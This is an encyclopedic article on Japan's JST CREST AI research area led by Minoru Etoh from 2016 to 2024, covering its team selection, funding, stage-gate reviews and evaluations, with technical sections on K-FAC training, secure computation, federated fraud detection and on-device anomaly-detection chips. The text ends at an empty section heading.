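# The JST CREST research area "Development and Integration of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Innovation Acceleration" (2016–2024)

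## What was this research area, and what was it meant to achieve?

"Development and Integration of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Innovation Acceleration" was a Japanese public research programme that ran from 2016 to March 2024. Minoru Etoh, an executive at the mobile operator NTT DOCOMO and later a professor at Osaka University, led it. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a research funder under Japan's science ministry, put about 4.8 billion yen into 18 teams from universities, national institutes and companies. The teams applied machine learning and data security to practical problems such as finding skipjack tuna, diagnosing epilepsy from brain waves, and helping banks look for fraud together without sharing their customers' data.

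The area's Japanese name, イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化, means roughly "creating and integrating base technologies of AI that help innovation emerge". The official English name comes from JST's *Research Programs Introduction 2017* (2017), which lists the term as fiscal 2016 to 2023. Japanese fiscal years end in March, so the area closed in March 2024. Teams joined in three yearly rounds, from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2018, and the last of them entered a second phase of funding in fiscal 2021. JST reviewed the whole area twice, using material dated February 2021 and January 2024. Both sets of material carry Etoh's name and are still the main record of what the area was for, although in them he was explaining his own programme to its funder.

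### From the ministry to the teams

The area belonged to CREST (Core Research for Evolutionary Science and Technology), JST's scheme for team research. According to JST's brochure *CREST* (2024), a team can receive 150 to 500 million yen over up to five and a half years. A sister scheme, PRESTO, supports individuals with much smaller sums. CREST funds what JST calls purposeful basic research, which is original work of high international standard that should yield the seeds of new technology, though not normally finished products.

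The ministry first sets a strategic objective, which describes what new technology the country needs and why. JST then opens one or more research areas to pursue it. Each area has a supervisor, who writes its policy, calls for proposals and picks 10 to 20 projects, usually over several rounds, with help from about ten advisers. The supervisor has a lot of discretion, and can require industry partners, add a midway checkpoint, and change, speed up or stop a running project.

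The research area was part of the AIP project (Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform), which the ministry was starting in 2016. The project covered AI, big data, the Internet of Things and cybersecurity, and the ministry hoped it would raise productivity in an ageing country with a shrinking workforce. *人工知能技術の俯瞰と先導的AIプロジェクトの紹介* (茂木, 2016), a slide talk from JST's own policy centre at the time of the launch, describes the project's two halves. One was a new centre at RIKEN, the national research institute, whose staff would develop new AI methods, use them in the sciences and in applications, and study their ethical and social effects. In the other, JST would use open calls to invite researchers at universities and elsewhere to form temporary teams. The fiscal 2016 budget was 1.45 billion yen for the RIKEN centre and an estimated 1.15 billion for JST's new projects, besides 2.85 billion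 for related JST projects from earlier years.

The first plan had tied the halves together more tightly. In planning slides from before the start, 文部科学省, the science ministry, proposed about a hundred small trial grants through JST and a stage gate (a review that only some projects pass) to narrow them down. The head of the RIKEN centre would have directed the whole scheme, and the centre would have absorbed some of the best projects. In 2016 JST opened a looser set of schemes, each with its own supervisor. They were Etoh's area under CREST, a PRESTO area on information technology for new social systems, and a scheme for researchers under 35. A coordinating body, the AIP Network Lab, linked them. Etoh's area also had small first grants and a stage gate, though the sums were far larger than in the plan. The head of the RIKEN centre, the machine-learning researcher Masashi Sugiyama, became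 one of Etoh's advisers.

### The strategic objective

The objective was to create integration technologies that make large and varied information usable, by means of AI technologies that were rapidly becoming more advanced and complex. Its full text is in JST's *研究領域「イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2021), the material for the interim evaluation. Hospitals, laboratories, cities and environmental sensors were accumulating varied data, but the ministry believed Japan did not yet have the base technology to analyse such data together and act on the results. It also wanted the security built early, before everything depended on it. The work was meant to make services more efficient and create new ones in transport, care, disaster response, robotics and other fields.

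The ministry broke this into three aims and gave examples for each:

- Technology to combine and analyse large, varied information for the benefit of society and the economy. One example was medical: software would process the masses of images from CT scanners and capsule endoscopes (cameras that a patient swallows) fast enough for diagnosis, and combine the findings with an analysis of electronic patient records to spot early signs of disease.
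- Technology for systems that adapt to circumstances. After a disaster, for instance, street cameras, mobile devices, medical equipment and cars that normally serve other purposes would form a network by themselves, so that rescuers could quickly see what had happened.
- Security technology for complex systems with many different kinds of parts. Here the ministry wanted, among other things, encryption that is light enough to run on all sorts of devices and still offers advanced functions.

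The research area paired data analysis with security because the ministry based its objective on two research trends. Analysts first mapped trends from citation patterns and a database of government grants. Experts then answered a questionnaire about the results, and two trends ranked highest: the fusion of AI, big data and the Internet of Things into future social systems, and research towards a secure online society. A workshop of academics and industry people discussed both, and the ministry wrote a single objective from them. The objective also fitted the cabinet's science and technology plan of January 2016, which called for a "super smart society", also known as Society 5.0, in which data from many systems would be used together.

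The objective was so broad that it ruled out very little. None of its three aims had a numerical target, and the ministry described the end state as a set of pictures of a future society, including one with uncongested city transport and care services that fit each person's needs. Etoh came to think that nobody could sensibly divide such an objective into technical sub-goals and complete them one by one. In JST's *研究領域「イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化」研究領域事後評価用資料* (2024), the material for the final evaluation, he argues that opportunities for both business and research arise as special cases, wherever a social problem and some data happen to come together. Etoh therefore had to define the real content of the area himself.

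### Etoh's diagnosis

Etoh's fields were pattern recognition, machine learning and data mining. When he took the job in 2016, he was a senior vice president at NTT DOCOMO and ran its innovation management department. While supervising the area, he also worked on machine translation and conversational interfaces. He later wrote that he had been lucky to see a succession of deep-learning techniques reach practical use, beginning with speech recognition.

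He started from a blunt claim: the weak point of Japanese AI research was implementation. In the 2021 material he put it in just those terms; in 2024 he added that the missing skill was implementation with a view of the whole path to a business. Basic work in machine learning was necessary, he argued, but a useful system also needs people who can

- choose the best available techniques and combine them,
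- build and run the result well, including its databases and parallel computing,
- prepare and look after the data, and
- deal with the relevant law and ethics.

In Etoh's view, the giant American and Chinese IT companies led in applications because they could do all of this together and at scale. His account is the judgement of an experienced executive. He gave no measurements to support it, and neither evaluation document tests it against, for example, the record of earlier Japanese programmes.

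Etoh wrote that competing head-on with those companies in implementation would achieve little. Instead, he wanted concrete cases that a team of a few dozen researchers and engineers could solve, in fields where Japanese society and industry had a definite problem. Information scientists would lead, working with the doctors, fisheries scientists or firms that had the problem.

A project's success then depends on how the team defines its problem. To explain this, Etoh borrowed a diagram from a 2003 book by the roboticist Takeo Kanade. It represents a broad field, such as logistics or health care, with a few useful, solvable sub-problems scattered across it. A team can claim the whole field, which reads well in a proposal but will probably never happen. It can choose an area that contains no useful sub-problem, or combine several scattered ones into a project that looks good but fails in the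 end. Etoh asked teams to focus narrowly on one sub-problem that matters. He also took a motto from Kanade: "Who said it first is not important. Who gets there first is."

Etoh had a second argument for building the area around problems instead of techniques. He wrote in JST's interim material that AI was moving so fast that a technical plan was useless after three years, whereas the social problems worth solving change more slowly. A team with a fixed problem can switch methods as better ones arrive. This argument is reasonable, but it appears in the record in 2021, five years in, and may be partly hindsight. The area did have a practical focus from the beginning. In slides shown in August 2016, 茂木 already told applicants to expect partnerships with companies or local governments, or the founding of a company. This focus also had a drawback, since a programme focused on applications can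 miss a change in the underlying technology, as this one did with large language models.

Besides producing systems, Etoh hoped to develop professors who could manage both inventing a technique and putting it into use, and he counted their growth among the results he should be judged on. These aims fit awkwardly in a scheme for basic research. He acknowledged that he was departing from CREST's usual style of management and asked the evaluators to treat this as an experiment.

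### The advisers and the neighbouring areas

The adviser panel followed from the same thinking. Active academics can tell whether a piece of work will make a good paper, Etoh reasoned, but someone who has run a business is better placed to tell whether a team has cut out a problem that will lead to something people use. From 2018 until the end the panel had ten members. Six were academics, in machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, databases, robotics and information security. The other four were the head of the AI business at the messaging company LINE, a specialist in marketing and innovation strategy, an expert in design and ethnography from Hitachi, and a co-founder of the investment firm WiL. (The head of GE Japan had served until March 2018.)

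Etoh said the business members had a real influence on which projects were selected. But he had chosen people at the level of division heads and deans, and he admitted in JST's final material that they were too busy for him to press them to take part. The interim evaluators had asked him to give the advisers more opportunities to guide the teams. He responded with online meetings and with site visits by the keener advisers.

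The panel had another gap, which is clearest in comparison with two neighbouring CREST areas. Norihiro Hagita, a robotics researcher, supervised an area on collaboration between people and machines from fiscal 2014 to March 2022. It was the first CREST area in information science to make ethical, legal and social issues a selection criterion, according to JST's *研究領域「人間と調和した創造的協働を実現する知的情報処理システムの構築」研究領域事後評価用資料* (2022). In fiscal 2020 JST opened an area on trusted AI systems under Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics, which runs until March 2028. Its aim is AI whose reliability and safety people can trust, according to JST's *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025).

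The three areas shared people. Etoh and Aizawa both advised Hagita, and Hagita advised Etoh but had no larger role in Etoh's area. Shiho Moriai, a cryptographer who led one of Etoh's teams, later advised Aizawa. Hagita's panel included a practising lawyer, and Aizawa's includes two specialists in the law and ethics of AI. Etoh's panel had neither, although he listed law and ethics among the things a working system needs.

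That fits the area's purpose of producing useful applications. It was not an AI safety research programme, and its teams did not set out to study whether advanced AI systems do what people intend, but some worked on specific safety problems. Two teams worked on ways to analyse confidential data without exposing it. Another used machine learning to detect and predict attacks on computer networks. A fourth tried to predict dangers and anomalies in fully self-driving vehicles to prevent accidents.

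## How were teams chosen, funded and judged?

Etoh received 140 applications over three yearly calls and funded 18 of them: ten in fiscal 2016, six in 2017 and two in 2018. That is about 13%, close to the 12.5% that JST reports for the PRESTO area under the same strategic objective.

### Choosing the teams

Applicants could propose either to solve a defined problem or to demonstrate a general-purpose technology. A problem-solving team had to understand the needs of an industry or a part of society, and design both a business model and a system that combined the best available techniques. Etoh hoped for results that would change how people live or how an industry works. A general-technology team would combine a technology such as video recognition, language processing or security with databases and cloud computing, and show that it had many uses. Etoh judged every proposal as one type or the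 other, and rejected those that fell in between.

For the problem-solving proposals he added a checklist, which he reproduced in JST's final material:

- Can the panel picture what about 300 million yen would produce?
- Does each member have a necessary role, or is the team just sharing out the money?
- Does the team already have enough funding from elsewhere?
- If the proposal relies on machine learning, does the team have the data, or a realistic way to get them?
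- Can the team build the system and keep it running?
- Will people still use the results in 10 or 20 years?
- Does the team start from a sub-problem of a sensible size, where it could win a large share?
- Are the leaders whom the area selects diverse?

Etoh also gave teams credit for taking risks. He wrote that "a project that cannot fail always fails," meaning that a team should attempt something it has thought through carefully but still cannot be sure will work.

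JST's slides for the interim evaluation record that reviewers scored proposals from S down to F, with roughly 10% getting an S and 20% an A. They also record that Etoh did not go by average scores. He wanted proposals that some reviewers loved and others disliked, and averaging would have ranked these too low. He favoured proposals that split the panel about seven to three, and funded some that three or more reviewers, including himself, had rejected on paper. He made the final decision after hearing the advisers, and credited the business people on the panel with making the seven-to-three choices possible.

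Etoh compared this to the way an investment firm picks companies. The comparison fits the selection method, but an investor eventually finds out whether the disputed investments made money. Etoh did not identify which of the 18 teams had split the panel, so nobody can compare them with the safer choices.

Nobody proposed work on basic technology for speech or natural language, which Etoh later regretted. No team worked on disaster response, although the strategic objective had named it. Apart from the security teams, Etoh counted only two teams working on general technology, Koichi Shinoda's in video recognition and Shin'ichi Satoh's in multimedia analysis.

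### Where the money went

JST capped the small phase at 75 million yen per team and the accelerated phase at about 300 million yen. The table lists the amount each team received, in millions of yen, according to JST's final material.

| Call | Leader | Subject | Small phase | Accelerated phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Masaaki Iiyama | Sustainable fishing | 72.6 | 228.3 |
| 2016 | Takenao Ohkawa | Managing grazing cattle | 114.8 | Ended |
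| 2016 | Shinpei Kato | Predicting danger in self-driving vehicles | 89.0 | 229.2 |
| 2016 | Taishiro Kishimoto | Detecting mental illness from language | 90.0 | Joined Satoh (Shin'ichi) |
| 2016 | Katsufumi Sato | Ocean data from marine animals | 85.3 | Ended |
| 2016 | Shin'ichi Satoh | Media analysis, later mental health | 70.5 | 323.0 |
| 2016 | Koichi Shinoda | Fast deep learning for video | 71.1 | 316.3 |
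| 2016 | Goichiro Hanaoka | Computing on confidential data | 80.6 | 300.5 |
| 2016 | Ryuji Hamamoto | Cancer diagnosis and treatment | 136.8 | Ended |
| 2016 | Shiho Moriai | Private data analysis across organisations | 81.0 | Joined Hanaoka |
| 2017 | Yoichi Ochiai | Devices for people with disabilities | 86.0 | 351.5 |
| 2017 | Tokuyasu Kakuta | Drafting legal documents | 64.7 | Ended |
| 2017 | Yuji Sekiya | Detecting cyberattacks | 85.9 | Ended |
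| 2017 | Toshihisa Tanaka | Epilepsy diagnosis from brain waves | 104.1 | 322.3 |
| 2017 | Hiroki Matsutani | Machine learning on small devices | 86.7 | 250.0 |
| 2017 | Ken'ichi Morooka | Cancer diagnosis from cell images | 92.8 | 256.8 |
| 2018 | Michiaki Hamada | Designing RNA-based drugs | 84.9 | 294.5 |
| 2018 | Takahiro Hara | Predicting customer behaviour across services | 85.9 | 308.6 |
| | **Total** | | **1,582.7** | **3,181.0** |

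Fourteen of the 18 teams exceeded the small-phase cap, and the same 14 received top-ups of up to 10 million yen each. Etoh could grant these at his discretion to help a team move towards practical use. The top-ups listed in JST's interim material total about 134 million yen. Kato's team used its top-up to demonstrate a small electric vehicle on a public road and a mock-urban test course, Katsufumi Sato's to survey olive ridley turtles in West Papua, and Moriai's to build a prototype and test it in banking work. Three teams went well over the cap plus a top-up, which Etoh attributed to the need for servers for Hamamoto and Tanaka and sensors for Ohkawa's cattle. He granted ten more top-ups in the accelerated phase.

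Most of the continuing teams planned to spend close to the 300 million yen limit, but Iiyama, Kato, Matsutani and Morooka planned for about 250 million. Etoh said this was because they had been associate professors when he selected them and so could not assemble large teams. He suggested their budgets as a guide for new projects in information science. But rank cannot be the whole explanation, because Tanaka and Ochiai were also associate professors, and Ochiai's team ended up with more funding than any other.

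### The stage gate

Etoh told the teams in advance that only about half of them would pass, because the budget could not fund more. He set out the criteria in September 2018, and the first review followed in the summer of 2019. Most of the criteria repeated the selection checklist, but he now required the whole team to organise itself around a clearly defined problem. A team could take on several related problems, but he would not accept a plan in which each group pursued its own small problem. Problem-solving teams had to plan to work with companies or similar partners.

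Etoh welcomed inventions, which he described as going from 0 to 1. He also accepted improvements to existing work, which he described as going from 100 to 120, if they would have a large effect and the gain clearly came from the CREST work. Every team had to show why it needed more public money.

The advisers had been watching the teams for over two years by then, and they mostly agreed. Eleven of the 18 teams continued, slightly more than the promised half. The first intake had the lowest continuation rate, with five of its ten teams continuing under their own leaders. Four of the six teams from 2017 continued, as did both teams from 2018.

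The advisers disagreed over two mergers. Etoh had warned that merging would not improve a team's chances and that he would rather see a new plan with new outside partners. Two pairs of teams merged anyway as they faced a review that would stop about half of the teams. Moriai's group joined Hanaoka's, the other team working on confidential data. Kishimoto, a psychiatrist, joined Satoh's team, which changed the most because Satoh stayed on as leader but took up Kishimoto's subject, applying media analysis to mental illness. Etoh approved both mergers after the applicants confirmed that each new team would work on one clear problem.

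Five teams ended. Etoh complained that people mistook the gate for a promotion for teams that had met their targets. He asked instead whether an idea needed another large investment from this particular programme, and gave Hamamoto's team at the National Cancer Center as an example. He judged that a company could now continue the team's endoscopy work without CREST, and in January 2021 the center announced that the resulting software had been approved as a medical device. The team's research on diagnosing other cancers restarted under PRISM, a government programme to expand public and private investment in research.

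Hamamoto's case shows that a team could leave because it had succeeded, but Etoh gave no such explanation for the other four. JST's interim material reports results from all of them. Ohkawa's team had developed a low-power radio system for tracking cattle, and Katsufumi Sato's had shown that temperature readings from diving turtles improve forecasts of sea temperature months ahead. Kakuta's had a prototype for drafting local-government legal documents, and Sekiya's had collected a large dataset on real cyber threats. There is no record of whether the panel thought these teams could manage alone or just preferred the others.

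### Visions instead of papers

Each leader whose team continued had to write a vision statement and agree on its wording with Etoh. Some had to resubmit theirs several times. Etoh then judged each team by its progress towards the vision rather than by its original plan. He observed that writing such a statement is routine in companies but was new to professors, and he suspected that the idea had not reached their collaborators and students.

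Some of the statements are much easier to check than others. Shinoda's team set a numerical target of making deep learning 100,000 times faster than it was at the time. Hanaoka's team set a 2028 deadline for technology that could safely process any kind of sensitive data. Progress would be hard to measure for Ochiai's team, which promised to sustain and develop a "cultural movement" among people who give support, people who receive it and people who walk alongside them.

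Etoh and some of the advisers followed progress through 26 site visits or online meetings in the small phase and 17 visits in the accelerated phase. Etoh left the choice of techniques to the researchers, who knew them best, and advised on building and running systems. He also asked teams to release their data, introduced them to companies and urged them to issue press releases. He encouraged papers but gave them little weight, because he believed a team writes them for itself and serves the world by achieving its vision.

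In 2024 Etoh called press releases an objective measure of social and economic contribution. This is hard to accept, since an institution writes its own announcements and chooses what to announce. He listed 13 entries for the accelerated phase in JST's final material. Five are exhibits at technology fairs, and others are workshops or the founding of an industry council. A few report findings, such as a trial of fraud detection with banks in March 2022. His other reason for the policy was that researchers should get used to explaining what their work is good for, and press releases seem better suited to that.

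He also tried to change how the researchers thought about business. He took team leaders to Silicon Valley twice and to Beijing once, and invited venture capitalists to the area's public symposia. After the first Silicon Valley trip, Moriai said that students there could naturally come to see starting a company as a career. Younger team members could apply for funding for their own projects under a scheme called AIP Challenge, and won 36 grants between fiscal 2017 and 2023.

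### Two favourable evaluations

Under JST's rules of March 2020, outside experts appointed by JST carry out an interim evaluation. They rely partly on the supervisor's own reports, and the people under review can respond. JST's rules from the previous year bar those people's relatives, departmental colleagues, close collaborators and direct competitors from serving as evaluators. The interim evaluators were therefore independent of Etoh, but JST had chosen them to judge its own programme. Neither evaluation report on the area names its evaluators.

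The overall grade was 優れている ("excellent") at the interim evaluation and 非常に優れていた (literally "was very excellent") at the final one. Both groups of evaluators liked the clear-cut selection and the mix of advisers. The final evaluators thought Etoh's approach could become a model.

In JST's interim evaluation report, the evaluators were more specific in their criticism than in their praise. They found the general-technology side rather thin and regretted that few women led teams. Moriai appears to have been the only one, so there would have been none after her team merged with Hanaoka's. Etoh had put diversity on his checklist, but he did not address this criticism in his reply to the evaluation.

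Etoh did respond to the evaluators' request for something like numerical indicators of how close each team was to its vision. He said that during the 17 later site visits he had set milestones such as numbers of users or client companies, prediction accuracy, and the release of open-source software. He left the details to the individual teams' reports, so his account of the area does not show how many milestones the teams set or met.

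The evaluators had also hoped for more exchange, especially between teams working on general technology and teams putting systems into use. Etoh answered that, apart from joint events, he had left this to the teams, and he asked the evaluators to consider that the teams already combined engineers with doctors, agricultural scientists and companies. Such a mix within teams does not ensure exchange between them. Elsewhere in the same document, Etoh acknowledged with regret that the teams had not discussed the underlying technology enough with each other or with other research areas.

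The interim evaluators also thought the teams had applied for too few patents and hoped for more with commercial value. Etoh had always let the teams decide whether to apply, although he considered patents desirable as evidence of what public money had achieved.

In JST's final evaluation report, the evaluators added that the panel would have been better with a specialist in ethical, legal and social issues. Hagita's neighbouring area had received specific praise in its JST evaluation for its legal adviser and ethical selection criteria. As an example of where such advice might have helped, the final evaluators warned that some of Satoh's media technology called for care because it could intensify the competition for people's attention online. His team had developed software that suggests hashtags to make social media posts more popular.

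### The argument over the gate

The interim evaluators wanted to see results from the accelerated phase before judging whether the stage gate had been a good idea. The final evaluators did not settle the question either. They said a gate does not necessarily suit university research, and told JST to keep comparing this way of running an area with others.

Etoh himself made the fullest case against the scheme, in JST's interim material. Japanese universities hire many project researchers on fixed terms, and he had heard that good ones will not come without five years of secure employment. A team that might close after two and a half years cannot offer that. Leaders also see termination as a failure. Entrepreneurs expect some of their businesses to fail, he wrote, but a professor who is not used to this will find the news crushing, and relations with the evaluators easily sour. He gave no figures,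 though he had little reason to exaggerate the faults of his own scheme.

He still did not consider the gate a mistake. He argued in 2024 that without it he could not have funded many of the proposals from associate professors. Teams that ran the full term received about 373 million yen each on average, so the same budget without a gate would have paid for roughly 12 or 13 teams. The gate allowed five or six more teams to start, but seven leaders lost their own projects halfway.

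The junior leaders also did well. JST's interim table lists seven who were associate professors when Etoh selected them, and all but Sekiya passed. This supports Etoh's claim that he had found good people, although the panel that had helped choose them also decided who passed.

But the small first grant let him take a chance on these people, and most of the complaints are about the cut-off that came afterwards. In 2021 Etoh suggested a way to keep small grants without the cut-off. He would replace a single five-year project of 500 million yen with five projects of 100 million each, and add money where a project needed it. Every team would then have five years, though with a basic budget of 20 million yen a year, compared with about 30 million in the small phase.

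In 2024 he proposed letting teams that fail the gate stay in CREST, without saying how much money they would get. He also suggested a more radical idea, a ten-year fund modeled on venture capital. It would invest in each project in successive rounds as that project became ready, instead of reviewing all projects on the same schedule. A fund leader with a staff would keep revising the problems and the technologies.

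JST has continued to use gates in other programmes. Its Mirai programme, which funds research towards social and economic goals, has one between a feasibility study and the full project, according to JST. A programme for carbon-neutral technologies that began in 2023 has the same two phases as Etoh's area, but JST states that its small phase lasts three and a half years.

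## What new computing methods came out of it, and why were language models missing?

Etoh gave papers little weight, but several continuing teams published methods that other researchers can examine and reuse. Koichi Shinoda's team worked on training neural networks faster, Goichiro Hanaoka's on computing with confidential data, Hiroki Matsutani's on a chip that learns by itself, and Michiaki Hamada's on designing RNA molecules. None of this work dealt with language, the field in which AI changed most while the research area was running.

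### Faster training

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often millions of them, until its errors are small. Ordinary gradient descent works out how the error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step downhill. It takes no account of how the weights interact, or of how much more some of them affect the output than others. Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, corrects for this. It multiplies the gradient g by the inverse of F, the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's predictions are to each pair of weights:

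new weights = old weights − η F⁻¹ g

Here η sets the step size. The correction can greatly reduce the number of steps, but F is enormous. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its F has a million rows and a million columns, or 10¹² entries. At four bytes per entry, storing F for this one layer takes four terabytes.

Shinoda's team used K-FAC, a method James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015. K-FAC builds one matrix from the layer's inputs and another from the gradients at its outputs. Each is 1,000 by 1,000, so together they have 2 million entries and fit in eight megabytes. Their Kronecker product, formed by multiplying each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, approximates F. A computer can invert this product by inverting the two matrices separately. The approximation assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent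 of its output gradients, and it ignores interactions between layers.

Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning*, made this work on a very large machine. They gave each graphics processor (GPU) its own layers to invert, and recomputed the small matrices only when these had changed noticeably. In one setting, recomputing less often cut the traffic for these matrices to 5.4% of its previous level and made each step 1.68 times as fast. They ran a standard test, training the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet. With 1,024 GPUs, the network reached 75.4% accuracy in 5.5 minutes and 1,760 steps. Other groups using ordinary gradient descent with the same number of images per step had needed about 2,500 to 3,500 steps.

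But each step took longer, and the method did not set a speed record. Osawa and colleagues list three earlier runs with ordinary gradient descent that took between 1.2 and 2.2 minutes and reached about the same accuracy or slightly better. All three used other hardware or more GPUs. The fastest used 2,048 GPUs of the same model, which works out at less than half the total GPU time of Osawa's run, although Osawa's 5.5 minutes include regular accuracy checks and the software differed. The paper does show that natural gradient descent can match well-tuned ordinary methods at this scale, which nobody had shown before.

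A separate paper explains why such a crude approximation might work. Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, studied networks whose layers are infinitely wide. Under ordinary gradient descent, some parts of the error in such a network shrink much faster than others. If one part halves at every step and another loses only 1%, then after ten steps the first is down to a thousandth of its size and the second is still at 90%. They proved that with the exact natural gradient every part shrinks by the same factor, and that K-FAC and several other approximations keep this property:

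f(t) = y + (1 − αη)ᵗ (f(0) − y)

Here f(t) is the network's output after t steps, y is the correct answer and α is a constant that depends on the approximation. If η equals 1/α, training finishes in one step. Keeping more of F does not always help. Also keeping the links between neighbouring layers made training unstable in a network with five layers but not in one with four.

The proof requires squared-error loss and, for K-FAC, a network with a single output. The theorem does not cover the ImageNet run, which used a different loss and trained ResNet-50, a network with 1,000 outputs and layers of ordinary width.

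JST's final material mixes up the two papers. Under the title of the ImageNet paper, Etoh summarised the proof and cited its selection for a talk at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Elsewhere he wrote that the number of layers goes to infinity, but it is the width of the layers that does. The ImageNet paper acknowledges a CREST grant. The paper with the proof acknowledges other grants from JST and from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, so its only link to the research area is Osawa's connection with the team.

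JST's reports also do not clearly separate the team's aims from its measured results. The vision statement gave the aim as deep learning 100,000 times faster, while a project map in JST's interim slides gave it as 1,000 times. In JST's final evaluation report, the evaluators listed the 100,000-fold speed-up among the area's achievements, without a benchmark or a starting point. The measured gains reported in JST's interim material are much smaller. The team made image recognition 100 times faster than on an ordinary processor and ten times faster than on a GPU by putting the network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for one task. Team member Hiroki Nakahara founded Tokyo Artisan Intelligence in March 2020 to build such systems for customers. The team also developed training algorithms for about 100,000 nodes of the supercomputer Fugaku, but that is the number of computers,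 not a gain in speed.

### Computing on data nobody can see

Hanaoka's team worked on secure computation, in which several computers process data that none of them can read. One common technique splits every number into random-looking shares. Suppose two hospitals want to add the numbers 7 and 12 without revealing them, using arithmetic that returns to 0 after 99. The first hospital picks 52 at random for server A and gives 55 to server B, because 52 + 55 = 107, which counts as 7. The second splits 12 into 91 for A and 21 for B. Each server adds its shares, so A gets 143, which counts as 43, and B gets 76. Neither server learns anything about the 7 or the 12, and the answer appears only when someone combines the two results, since 43 + 76 = 119, which counts as 19.

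The servers can add hidden numbers easily, but to multiply or compare them they must exchange messages, and the delays add up. Sorting a table is especially difficult because seeing which rows change places reveals something about their contents. One solution is to shuffle the rows first, in an order hidden from both servers. The servers can then compare rows openly, because a row's position can no longer be linked to a particular person.

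Two servers can shuffle data without seeing it. Server A chooses a secret order, and server B masks its shares with random numbers and sends them to A, which adds its own shares and rearranges the masked list. The servers then use random numbers prepared in advance to turn the result into fresh shares. They repeat the process with the roles reversed, so each server holds only one of the two rearrangements.

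Hanaoka and colleagues presented a new two-party shuffle in 2021 at ACM CCS, a major computer security conference. According to JST's final material, it uses specially constructed sets of random numbers, needs the fewest possible message exchanges, and runs more than 100 times faster than earlier two-party shuffles. Etoh did not give the table sizes or network speeds behind that figure, which matter because delays between the servers can take up most of the running time. The team used the shuffle to speed up sorting and joining two tables on a shared key, such as a customer number.

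The shuffle is at the core of QueryAhead, a tool the team developed with ZenmuTech so that people without training in cryptography could run such computations. By early 2021 they were discussing a business based on it with Nomura Research Institute, a large consulting and IT firm. The team later used QueryAhead to build several systems at the request of outside companies and organisations, including one that matches buyers and properties without revealing either side's data. Etoh chose this as one of the area's two outstanding results, arguing that the main barriers to secure computation had been users' lack of trust and the inconvenience of using it. He said the systems were designed for real operation, but did not report how many users or transactions they had.

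The team's work with banks used a different technique, federated learning, and came from Shiho Moriai's group, which had merged into Hanaoka's team. Fraudulent transfers are rare, so a single bank has few examples to learn from, and it cannot simply give its customers' records to a competitor. Instead, each bank trains the same model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model's weights. If training at one bank raises a weight by 0.06 and training at another raises it by 0.02, the shared model might raise it by 0.04. These changes can still reveal something about the underlying records, so privacy-preserving versions also encrypt or mask the changes.

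Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, Kobe University and the company Eltes began looking for banks to take part in February 2019. They started with one and had five by May 2020. In March 2022 they announced that the shared approach had improved detection of transfers by fraud victims and had identified fraudulent accounts early. Etoh reported that combining several banks' data gave high accuracy and clearly outperformed the banks' existing rule-based systems. He did not give figures for frauds caught or false alarms, both of which a bank would need to decide whether to use the system. He also did not report that any bank had adopted it.

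### A chip that learns on the spot

Factories often use neural networks to detect when a machine starts behaving oddly. Engineers usually train the network on a server and copy it to a small device beside the machine, but the copy goes out of date as the machine ages or its surroundings change. Matsutani's team wanted the network to keep learning on the device.

Tsukada, Kondo and Matsutani (2019), in *A Neural Network-Based On-device Learning Anomaly Detector for Edge Devices*, used a network with a single hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random and never change. Only the weights leading out of it, β, need training, and an existing algorithm called OS-ELM can update them from one new sample at a time:

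P′ = P − (P hᵀ h P) / (1 + h P hᵀ)

β′ = β + P′ hᵀ (t − hβ)

Here h is the hidden layer's response to the sample, t is the output the network should give, and P is a matrix that summarises the samples so far. The superscript T turns a row into a column, and the dashes mark updated values. In a network with one hidden node these are all ordinary numbers, so a step is easy to follow. Take P = 0.5, β = 1, h = 2 and t = 3:

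- The network's output is hβ = 2, so its error is 1.
- The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, and P falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 1/3, or about 0.167.
- β rises by 0.167 × 2 × 1, to about 1.33.
- The output for the same sample is now about 2.67, so a single step has removed two-thirds of the error.

Because P has fallen, the next sample changes β less. The chip can discard each sample after using it. Because it handles one sample at a time, it can divide by a number instead of inverting a matrix, as larger batches would require. Tsukada and colleagues also added a forgetting factor that raises P again, so old data gradually lose influence.

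To detect faults, the network learns to reproduce its own input, which makes it an autoencoder. It has fewer hidden nodes than inputs, so it has to rely on regular patterns in the data. Suppose three sensors on a healthy motor always rise and fall together. Given the readings 2, 4 and 6, the trained network might return 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0, a mean squared error of less than 0.01. If the third sensor drops to 1, the network may still return about 5, because that fits the pattern it learned. The error then rises to more than 5, which is above the user's threshold, and the device raises an alarm.

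In the published example of this procedure, the device learns from every sample, including those it has just flagged, so it could gradually stop flagging a lasting fault. *An On-Device Federated Learning Approach for Cooperative Model Update between Edge Devices* (2020), which uses the same kind of network, recommends rejecting high-error samples before training.

Tsukada and colleagues tested anomaly detection on five public datasets, including handwritten digits and sensor readings from electric drives. Conventionally trained autoencoders did slightly better when the normal data stayed the same, by about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the team's method did better when the definition of normal kept changing during the test. On a small FPGA board, the method learned from a sample in about a millisecond or less. It trained roughly two to seven times faster than the software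 versions and used between a fifth and a twenty-fifth of the power.

The semiconductor maker Rohm joined the team for the accelerated phase and worked on turning the method into a chip that uses only tens of milliwatts. The team also tried the method on 13 kinds of household appliance, and in 2019 began a trial on equipment in a Tokyo data centre. The chip was Etoh's other outstanding result. In January 2024 he wrote that a Japanese manufacturer planned to sell it. The final evaluators also called it a planned product, so the chip had not yet reached the market when the programme closed.

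### Generating RNA

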